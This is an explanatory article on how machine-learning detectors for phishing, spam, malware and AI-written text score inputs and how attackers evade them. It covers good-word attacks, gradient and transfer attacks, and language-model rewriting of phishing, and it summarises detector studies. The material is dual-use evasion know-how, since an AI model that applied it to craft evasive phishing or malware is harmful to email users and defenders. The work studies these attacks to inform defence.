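# How AI-written content and obfuscated malware evade machine-learning detectors

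## What does a learned detector do, and what counts as evading it?

A learned detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into suspect and unsuspect. Email providers use such detectors against phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), antivirus companies use them against malware (malicious software), and some schools and publishers use them to judge whether a language model wrote a text. The volume of malware leaves little choice but to automate detection. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, a figure that *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites as background. Every learned detector turns the input into numbers, computes a score from them and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

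Evasion means changing an input so that a trained detector misses it while the input still serves its maker's purpose. The problem is older than today's neural networks. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed that small changes to the wording of spam could get it past a filter, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026).

### An email on its way to a verdict

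Suppose an email asks an employee to confirm payroll details through a link. The detector first needs numbers that describe the message, called features. Some features describe its form. The *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), a collection of labelled emails for training phishing detectors, lists the sender's domain, the number of links, the number and type of attachments, and the language. Other features come from the wording. Chakravorty and ElSayed (2026) used only the body text in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*. Their software removes very common words, reduces the rest to their base forms, and gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a value. The value rises with the term's frequency in this message and falls with its frequency across all messages.

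A model then combines the features into a score. Chakravorty and ElSayed got their best results from logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training finds weights that push the scores of phishing examples towards 1 and those of harmless ones towards 0. This fairly simple detector classified 95.41% of emails correctly. An email's form and wording seem to provide different evidence. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) tested six classifiers on synthetic company email and found that they generally performed best with both form and wording features. A phisher who improves only the wording therefore leaves some of the evidence unchanged.

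The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, adds up the scores of the rules an email matches and treats a total of 5.0 or more as spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes that default as quite aggressive and recommends around 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. Policy then determines what happens to the email. By default, Microsoft 365 moves spam to the junk folder and phishing to quarantine, and users cannot release "high confidence phishing" messages from quarantine themselves.

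### A program on its way to a verdict

For programs, the older method is the signature. An analyst picks out a short sequence of bytes unique to a known malicious file, and the antivirus product blocks any file that contains it. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, pointed out that signatures usually fail on new malware even when it does the same things as the old. VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products, still relies on products that use signatures for known threats, and heuristics (rules of thumb) and machine learning for new or changed ones, according to Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*.

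Most learned malware detectors use static analysis, meaning they classify a file without running it. A Windows program has a prescribed layout: headers that specify how the operating system should load it, a table of sections, and the sections, which hold code, data and other content such as icons. Most static detectors for Windows files analyze these parts in one of two ways.

In one approach, experts choose the features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released a public dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows files, which became a standard benchmark. Its software describes each file with 2,351 numbers, including the file's size, the size of its sections, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and how many pieces of text look like web addresses. A program can import any number of functions from Windows libraries, so a hashing step sorts their names into 1,024 fixed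 slots. The numbers go to a model made of 100 small decision trees, each of which applies a chain of yes-or-no tests. Training adds the trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

MalConv, the detector that Raff and colleagues built, reads a file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them, instead of features chosen by experts. It converts each byte into a short list of numbers learned in training. A neural network then passes 128 pattern filters over the file in windows of 500 bytes and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurred. The final layers turn those 128 responses into a score. Keeping only the strongest responses makes sense because programmers can arrange the parts of a Windows file in almost any order, and because a few malicious bytes may sit inside an otherwise ordinary program. However, the model still relied on the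 file's formal structure. When Raff and colleagues traced which regions had influenced its output on 224 files, about 60% of those regions were in the header.

### Two errors and one threshold

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or human-made inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious or AI-made inputs that it misses. An accuracy figure such as 95.41% combines the two, so it doesn't show which error the detector makes. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* reports them separately. In its example statistics for the 5.0 threshold, the filter flagged 9 of 29,452 legitimate emails (0.03%) and missed 688 of 27,908 spam emails (2.47%). *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, on jmason.ie, explains that the imbalance is intentional because most people mind losing a genuine message far more than seeing an extra piece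 of spam.

Anderson and Roth's test set has 100,000 harmless and 100,000 malicious files, which makes the trade-off easy to express in file counts. They trained MalConv on the same files as their own tree-based detector and reported results for both at two thresholds. The counts below are approximate and calculated from their percentages.

| Detector | Threshold chosen for | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
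|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.1% false positives | 100 | 7,010 |
| EMBER trees | 1% false positives | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| MalConv | 0.1% false positives | 100 | 7,800 |
| MalConv | 1% false positives | 1,000 | 2,700 |

The first two rows use the same trees with different cut-offs. The looser cut-off catches about 5,200 more malicious files but raises about 900 more false alarms. That trade-off looks good on a test set that is half malware, but much less so on a real computer, where nearly every file is harmless.

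The figures probably overstate how well both detectors work. Anderson and Roth excluded doubtful cases by labelling a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and harmless only if none had. They called the resulting dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues updated it with 3.2 million newer files in six formats, and required only five unrelated products to agree before labelling a file malicious. Their decision-tree detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate. This lower figure does not mean that detectors have got worse, because the files, formats and labels were different.

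Two detectors with nearly equal scores on one test set can perform very differently on other files. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same files and compared them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are right. On test files from the same period as the training data, the EMBER trees and MalConv both scored 0.99. On files dated 2019 to 2022, at least a year newer than anything in training, the trees fell to 0.78 and MalConv to 0.52. The researchers also altered malicious files by growing amounts and measured how well detection held up, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The trees scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18.

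Raw-byte detectors have improved since MalConv. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and in their main comparison gave it only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It missed 245 of 17,211 malicious files and flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless ones, so both error rates were below 2%. Among files whose bytes look almost random, which is typical of packed (compressed or encrypted) programs, it flagged 14.24% of the harmless ones and missed 0.08% of the malicious ones, so it was close to treating randomness itself as a sign of malware.

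### Running the program instead

Dynamic analysis judges a program by what it does when run, usually in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs actions such as starting other processes, deleting files or changing system settings. An attacker can easily change a file's appearance, but changing its behaviour risks losing the intended harmful effect. However, sandboxes are slow and resource-intensive, some malware detects the sandbox and hides its harmful behaviour, and the sandbox may lack something the malware needs in order to act, as Raff and colleagues noted when they chose static analysis. Static analysis can also stop a file before it runs.

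Saul and colleagues compared static and behavioural detection on about a year of Windows files, after training on the first month. A static decision-tree model caught 93.6% of the malware with 0.10% false positives. Behavioural rules that a language model wrote from sandbox logs caught 94.2%, but with 1.60% false positives. The rules held up better as malware changed. A vote between the static model, the rules and a language model reading the logs did best, catching 96.4% with 0.03% false positives. Behaviour is therefore useful evidence, but on these data it was no replacement for the static model.

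### Harm and origin are different questions

Phishing and malware detectors classify content by whether it is harmful, while AI-text detectors classify it by whether AI wrote it. Neither property establishes the other, though people often confuse them, perhaps because criminals do use language models to write phishing emails. An email filter built on an AI-text detector would block a harmless meeting reminder that a manager drafted with a language model and deliver a fake invoice that a swindler typed by hand.

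Microsoft documents five verdicts for its email filter: spam, high confidence spam, phishing, high confidence phishing and bulk. None of them concerns who or what wrote the message.

Whether a detector judges origin or harm affects what counts as an error and as successful evasion. A false positive from a phishing filter means a lost email, while one from an AI-text detector can mean falsely accusing a student of using AI. Someone who rewrites AI text until it passes as human has evaded an origin detector, even if the text is an innocent cover letter. If the text is a phishing email, the same rewriting may not help it get past a filter that checks the link and the sender's domain. Origin is also harder to label than harm. A program that steals passwords is malware whoever wrote it, but a paragraph that a person drafted and a language model polished has no obviously correct label.

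### What the evader knows and has to preserve

A detector can miss a malicious input that nobody designed to evade it. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first and at least five detected later. Some of the files' makers may have tried to avoid detection, while others may simply have written something new. To isolate the effect of deliberate changes, researchers use the evasion rate, the share of previously detected inputs that pass after being altered. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and 450 of those 900 pass after an attacker alters them all, the evasion rate is 50%. The false-negative rate over all 1,000 files rises from 10% to 55%, assuming the 100 files missed originally still pass.

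Evasion leaves the detector unchanged. Poisoning, a separate problem with its own defences, corrupts the examples from which the detector learns. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) therefore places poisoning at the stage of building the dataset, long before deployment.

The difficulty of evasion depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal weights, and can calculate which changes would lower the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only verdicts or scores, and has to learn from the responses to altered inputs or build a substitute model to practise on. In *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) consider black-box attacks harder but closer to real conditions, since outsiders rarely have a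 vendor's model. White-box tests are still worth running because they show the worst case. Black-box access can be easy to get. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research which found that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until nothing flags them.

The attacker also has to keep the input useful, which means different things for programs and messages. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Such examples first became famous in image recognition, where the usual requirement is that a person should notice no difference. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so the changes don't have to be subtle, but the program must still run and do its damage, which is a stricter requirement. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the numbers a detector computes, from the problem space of real files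 and messages. An attacker can easily write down a list of 2,351 numbers that the EMBER trees would score as harmless, but producing working malware with those numbers is harder, and no such malware may exist.

Attackers can change text more freely than they can change a program. The recipient of a phishing email has never seen an earlier version, so the attacker can paraphrase it freely as long as it still persuades the recipient to follow the link or make the payment. Someone disguising AI-written text has to keep its meaning and quality. These looser requirements are harder for researchers to check, because they can run an altered program in a sandbox to see whether it still does what the original did, but they have to test a rewritten email on people to see whether it still deceives them.

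## Why can an accurate detector still be easy to fool?

Developers measure a detector's accuracy on test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. The 95.41% that Chakravorty and ElSayed reported for their phishing detector is therefore an average over emails like the ones they collected. An attacker instead looks for a version of their own email that the detector gets wrong. An error that would occur once in ten thousand ordinary emails is enough if the attacker can produce it at will. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, which depends on how the detector handles the worst input an attacker can produce.

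### Innocent words in spam

Researchers first studied this problem in spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from errors. The adversary gains when a malicious message passes but loses some value with every change to it, since a spammer has no use for an email that no longer sells anything. The adversary therefore looks for the change that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain. The game differs from ordinary concept drift (change over time in what harmful and harmless inputs look like) because the inputs change in response to the classifier.

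The test used naive Bayes, then the usual method for spam filters. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of each other. On a logarithmic scale, it adds up one weight per word, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. After a simulated spammer added at most 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. It still flagged only 2 legitimate messages, so checking false positives would not have revealed the problem. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408.

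These figures are close to a worst case. The simulated spammer knew the filter completely, and the legitimate messages all came from a linguistics mailing list, whose vocabulary was probably easy to imitate. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that worked out how the spammer would respond. It missed only 93 messages with added words, but the spammer didn't know about the adjustment. When the two sides played repeatedly, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and then they started counting as such again.

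Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how well a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which here is the same model as the logistic regression in Chakravorty and ElSayed's phishing detector. The table shows how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

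| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text, without testing the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could send it test messages. Training had given some words large negative weights, so a spammer who found those words needed to add only a few of them. Without test messages, the maximum entropy filter was harder to fool than the other, so greater accuracy doesn't always make a filter more vulnerable. Adding random dictionary words even backfired, probably because so many spammers had already used them. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Adversarial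 Learning*, gives efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear filter flags any email that scores above 2. A message asking an employee to confirm payroll details has suspicious features that total 3.7, so the filter flags it. The sender then adds six ordinary words, each with a weight of −0.4. The score falls to 1.3 and the email passes, with its request unchanged. The filter's owner could lower the threshold to 1 and accept more false positives, but one more such word would lower the score to 0.9 and the email would pass again.

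An attacker can also leave every feature nearly as it was. Suppose each feature may move by at most a small amount ε. The attacker lowers the features with positive weights by ε and raises those with negative weights by ε, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The total movement is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the score by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, although each feature contributes only 0.001. If the 1,000 features moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. Random errors in the input are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. The gap widens with the number of features. With 10,000 features of the same kind, the attacker's changes move the score by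 10 and random ones by about 0.1.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently and by any amount. But a word is either in an email or not, and changes to malware must leave the program working.

### Following the gradient

In a linear model, the weights show the attacker which way to move each feature. A neural network has no single weight per feature, but anyone who knows the network can calculate its gradient, which states how much the output would change for a small change in each feature. The gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker calculates it for the input at hand. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line method:

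η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the error that training is meant to reduce, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of J with respect to the input. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a linear model, this gives the same result as the calculation above.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. After they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, it got 99% wrong, though people could still read the digits.

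A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had coined the term "adversarial example" for such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image network give a wrong label of their choice, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried on every network they studied. They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so strong that they were hardly readable, but deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

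*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a document's structure. Removing parts of a PDF can corrupt it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. The attack looked for the version of a file with the lowest malicious score within a set number of additions. Adding 5 to 10 keywords hid almost every malicious file from a linear detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The search worked on keyword counts rather than actual files, but Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to produce PDFs with the desired counts.

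Neural networks seemed much more resistant to the first attack in this experiment because their scores barely changed around most malicious files, which left the search with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards files that resembled known legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often, so the first attack's failure had not shown that the networks were safe.

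### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker needs knowledge of a model to compute its gradients, and some models don't have useful ones. The EMBER trees from the previous section apply yes-or-no tests, so a tiny change in a feature usually has no effect on the score. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, an attacker can instead train a substitute model that does have gradients and attack that. An attack through a substitute works only if changes that fool the substitute also fool the original, which researchers call transfer.

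Attacks that evade one detector often evade others. Biggio and colleagues trained substitute detectors on just 100 PDF files, which they labelled with the target detector's verdicts. Attacks designed against the substitutes evaded the target almost as often as attacks designed with full knowledge of it.

Images altered to fool one network can also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered just enough to fool a network trained on the first half fooled one trained on the second only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the same changes by more than half, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The enlarged changes transferred 98% of the time between two networks of different sizes trained on the same half.

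Letting several similar models vote does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in random choices made during training. The group misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9% of images altered to fool just one. This result may not apply to the vote that Saul and colleagues used for malware, which combined evidence from a file's contents with evidence from its behaviour, because the twelve networks all received the same pixels.

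Goodfellow and colleagues argued that changes transfer between models because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and so have similar weaknesses. A change can also carry over from one input to another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported barely visible patterns that each fooled an image network on most natural images. Spammers had already relied on something similar, since a good list of innocent words works in more than one email.

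### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, too rare to appear in a test set but present near almost every input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that neural networks behave too much like linear models, because designers choose forms that are easy to train, and that many small changes therefore add up as in the formula above. As evidence, they moved an image progressively further in the direction given by the gradient. The wrong verdict persisted over a wide range, which tiny pockets wouldn't produce. They also tested a model that responds strongly only near patterns it has learned. It still made many errors on altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

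Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that accurate models can be easy to fool because of patterns in the data they learn from. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Some features are useful but not robust, so they help on ordinary inputs, but a small change can make them predict the wrong label.

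Their main experiment tested whether such fragile features really carry information. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took each training image and picked a different class for it, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the image slightly, so that an existing network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
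4. They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images alone, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network learned something useful from the alterations, which suggests they were not just meaningless quirks of the first network. When the new labels were random, it classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of that success may have come from visible features that leaked into the altered images. A stricter version ruled this out by always giving the same wrong label to the same class, so visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained this way still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly.

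This explanation also accounts for transfer, since models with similar training data will pick up the same fragile features. It fits spam filters well, because words common in legitimate mail do predict that an email is legitimate until a spammer includes them. A malware detector that treats traces of packing as a sign of malware relies on a similar clue. The linear account is compatible with this explanation, since it describes how small changes add up, while Ilyas and colleagues describe why the model gives weight to the features.

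A third explanation is that detectors are trained on too little data. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a small training set has few or no examples in large parts of the feature space, so training does little to determine the score there. That must be true of some inputs, but it can't fully explain the problem. Adversarial examples transfer between networks that have no training images in common, and the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated also help classify new photographs. More data from the same source would only add evidence that such features are useful.

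In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell two of these causes apart. They retrained the attacked network four times from different random starting points, then ran each image through these copies before and after the attack. If the copies' output changed a lot, the attack had altered features that all the networks used, but if it hardly changed, the attack had exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network.

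Both happened, and the mix depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. When each pixel could move by only 1 step out of 255, the copies hardly reacted to 64.3% of the successful attacks. Crawford and colleagues counted a reaction as small if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between two unaltered images from the classes concerned. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. At 8 steps, then, attackers relied almost entirely on shared features, which suggests that keeping a model secret won't make it safe.

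The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. A method that smooths out sharp dips in the model's error reduced the share of blind spots at 3 steps from 39.6% to 16.2%, but it didn't make the shared features harder to manipulate. Adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs, did make them harder to manipulate. The blind spots lay in sharply curved regions, which a purely linear explanation would not predict.

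*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers another kind of evidence for shared features. A change calculated for one network usually looks like noise, but averaging the changes calculated for several networks on the same image revealed shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog. All of this evidence comes from images, and the balance between shared features and blind spots may differ for emails or programs.

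### Have larger and newer models fixed it?

Better accuracy alone hasn't made models hard to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that an attacker could often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing, and it treated robustness as a separate measure of progress. Theorists still find the weakness widespread. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title about networks that slide pattern filters over their input, as MalConv does.

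The evidence on large language models is mixed. In *Position*, a paper on attacks against such models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones. But they think the worst case has barely improved, because most models can still produce harmful output under attack. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of longer reasoning or safety training. It also covers chatbots and AI agents, so it provides little direct evidence about language models used as phishing or malware detectors.

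Rando and colleagues also argue that progress has become harder to measure. In the older image experiments, an attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and success meant a wrong label. An attacker facing a language model can write anything, and success may depend on whether the reply is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge that, and it can make mistakes too. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a result may be impossible to repeat.

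The worst case is also harder to find for text. Text changes in whole words or characters, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks than they are with pixels, and people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A model that withstands an automated attack may therefore still be vulnerable, as were the neural networks that seemed to resist the first attack by Biggio and colleagues.

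Some of these difficulties are smaller for a detector, because an email either is phishing or isn't, so researchers can count the errors. But a phisher can choose words as freely as anyone attacking a chatbot. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem scientifically study narrow, well-defined versions of it. The best-known version, resisting small changes to an image, remains largely unsolved after more than a decade of work.

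## How does AI-written content get past phishing and abuse filters?

Spammers who padded their messages with innocent words left the suspicious ones in place. A language model can write the whole message in ordinary language, with few suspicious words. The sender doesn't need to know how the filter works, because text that reads like routine business mail will lack many of the features the filter learned from older phishing.

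### Which cues disappear

Many older phishing emails were recognizable by their bad writing. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu et al., 2025) lists poor grammar, misspellings, odd word combinations and inconsistent formatting as signs, and cites an earlier detector that reached 97% accuracy by looking for grammatical errors and inconsistent language. A language model makes few such errors, even when the sender writes badly.

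Language models can also avoid the stock phrases that filters look for. A filter may learn that "verify your account" is typical of phishing, but a model can make the same request in words that mostly occur in harmless mail. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of phishing and legitimate emails and found that AI-written phishing was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was.

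When a campaign sends the same text to thousands of people, the provider can block the remaining copies and similar messages after a few recipients report it, even if its filter missed the first ones. If a language model writes each message separately, two emails from the same campaign may not share a single sentence, so a report of one does little to help the provider recognize the next by its wording.

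Attackers also have less need for crude urgency ("within 30 minutes"), because language models can use other forms of persuasion and mention the recipient's job or interests. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared 3,937 targeted phishing emails from an industry reporting service with AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts. Only 8.6% of the reported emails were personalised, compared with 75–92% of the AI-written ones, and 51% of the reported emails read as natural language. Language models scored the emails and may favour text like their own.

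Criminals don't necessarily use these abilities well. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), the security company's review of the year's email attacks, calls the reality "much sloppier" than warnings about AI suggest.

### What rewording leaves in place

Filters can also use evidence that doesn't depend on wording. For example, a receiving mail server can check whether the domain in the sender's address authorised the server that sent the message. Improving the text won't help an impostor pass this check. However, the check only establishes which domain the email came from, so a phisher can pass it by registering a lookalike domain or taking over a real account.

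Links have to lead somewhere that serves the attacker, and a filter can examine the domain, the redirects and the final page. It can also check an attachment's type and contents, and the sending account's history, such as whether the account has emailed this recipient before or has suddenly started emailing hundreds of strangers.

An attacker can reword a phishing email, but it must still get the reader to do something, such as hand over payroll details. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most existing detectors relied too heavily on wording that attackers can change. They proposed checking how the things mentioned in an email relate to each other, since the purpose of the attack limits those relations. For example, an email may claim to come from the payroll department but link to an unrelated domain, and rephrasing the email doesn't remove that mismatch. Filters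 find the request harder to recognise than a link, because a writer can soften it or spread it over several sentences. Scams that only ask for a reply leave even less evidence.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) measured how much it helps to see an email's sender, links and attachment names as well as its text. The researchers collected 3,300 real emails, produced six AI-written variants of each, and asked two language models to sort all 23,100 into phishing, spam and valid mail. Given only the subject and body, Qwen-2.5-72B classified 1,190 phishing emails as valid and Gemini-3.1-Pro classified 33 as valid. Adding the other details reduced these numbers to 882 and 13, and reduced the number of valid emails that Gemini classified as phishing from 398 to 215. The benefit may be smaller on real mail, because a language model had invented many of the links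 and attachment names. Its instructions required deceptive domains for phishing and allowed real company domains for legitimate mail, which made the two easier to tell apart.

### Ten detectors on human and AI-written phishing

In their survey *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025; current version 2026) tested ten detectors on both kinds of phishing. Five came from academic research: XGBoost, T5-Phishing, PiMRef, ScamLLM and SecureNet. The five they call industrial were Phishing Email Agent, Rspamd, SpamScanner, SpamAssassin and PhishingV3. These five are programs anyone can download, so the results don't cover the filters inside Gmail or Microsoft 365. The researchers ran all ten detectors as published, without further training.

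The researchers used public test data from the past three years, excluding any collections that a detector's developers had reported using for training or validation. They labelled each message as phishing or harmless, and as human-written or AI-written. They then grouped the AI-written phishing by what the attacker had controlled, for example the scenario, the information about the victim, the rewriting of an existing email, or an automated process for producing many emails. For the last group, they rebuilt a published process and ran it with six language models.

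Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes. TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of harmless emails passed, and FP the number wrongly flagged:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are phishing, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 20 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 96% and its MCC is about 0.78. A detector that flags nothing would still be 90% accurate, but by convention its MCC is 0.

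Like accuracy, the coefficient doesn't show which error has increased. In this example, it would fall to about 0.53 if the detector caught 46 phishing emails instead of 80, or if it still caught 80 but wrongly flagged 105 harmless emails instead of 20.

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the AI-written collections. The table shows six of them, including the one that improved.

| Detector | MCC, human-written | MCC, AI-written |
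|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.7791 | 0.5276 |
| ScamLLM | 0.6324 | 0.4169 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.4514 | 0.3099 |
| Email Agent | 0.2174 | 0.2749 |
| Rspamd | 0.2140 | 0.1932 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.0815 | −0.0444 |

SecureNet was the best detector on human-written mail, but its performance dropped sharply on AI-written mail. T5-Phishing was hardly better than guessing even on human-written mail, although its developers had reported a 98.96% success rate in identifying AI-written phishing, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. A detector can evidently do well on one collection of AI-written phishing and poorly on another.

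Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their human-written and AI-written collections differ in more than who wrote them, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline AI caused. Scores can fall sharply even when the new emails are real. The best F1 score that Kulal and colleagues obtained fell from 99.49% on their original test set to 84.39% on a separate set of real emails, mostly from later years.

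### Why persuasion became a weaker clue

Chen and colleagues also examined whether persuasive language still separates phishing from harmless mail. They used a model to score messages for six principles of persuasion: authority, scarcity, liking, reciprocity (offering something in return), social proof (appealing to what others do) and commitment. They compared 21 pairings of these principles, including each principle with itself.

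In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than harmless mail on all 21 pairings. The effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen phishing email would outscore a randomly chosen harmless one about 55% to 65% of the time, depending on the pairing. In AI-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two pairings, where it would outscore harmless mail only about 52% of the time. Harmless mail scored slightly higher on twelve pairings, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

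AI-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing, but harmless mail changed even more when AI wrote it. The median score for liking paired with itself rose by 0.699 in phishing and 0.807 in harmless mail. A filter can therefore lose persuasive language as a clue because ordinary people also use language models, even if phishers do nothing to evade it.

SecureNet tended to miss phishing that scored high on liking, while XGBoost and Rspamd were more likely to catch it.

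Explicit requests seemed to affect detection more than general style did. Chen and colleagues took phishing emails that SecureNet caught and compared those PhishingV3 also caught with those it missed. Among the missed emails, urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common, depending on which language model had written them. Mentions of logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points less common. Conversational wording differed by less than 4 points. These are correlations, but they suggest that PhishingV3 depends on a fairly small set of tell-tale requests.

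### Changing only the rewriting or only the generator

Two further tests by Chen and colleagues avoid some of the problems of comparing different collections. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The first method mainly replaced words with synonyms, the second followed fixed rules, and the third let a language model rephrase freely while keeping names and other details consistent. They credit the third method to *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), which had used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rephrase phishing emails and tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on them.

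The choice of method significantly changed which messages the detectors caught. The table gives the MCC of four detectors under two of the methods.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.7356 | 0.4557 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.6560 | 0.4545 |
| ScamLLM | 0.5700 | 0.0122 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.2257 | 0.4180 |

No single method of rewording emails was the hardest for every detector. ScamLLM could barely tell phishing from harmless mail after free rewriting, but SpamAssassin did better on freely rewritten emails than on those reworded with synonyms.

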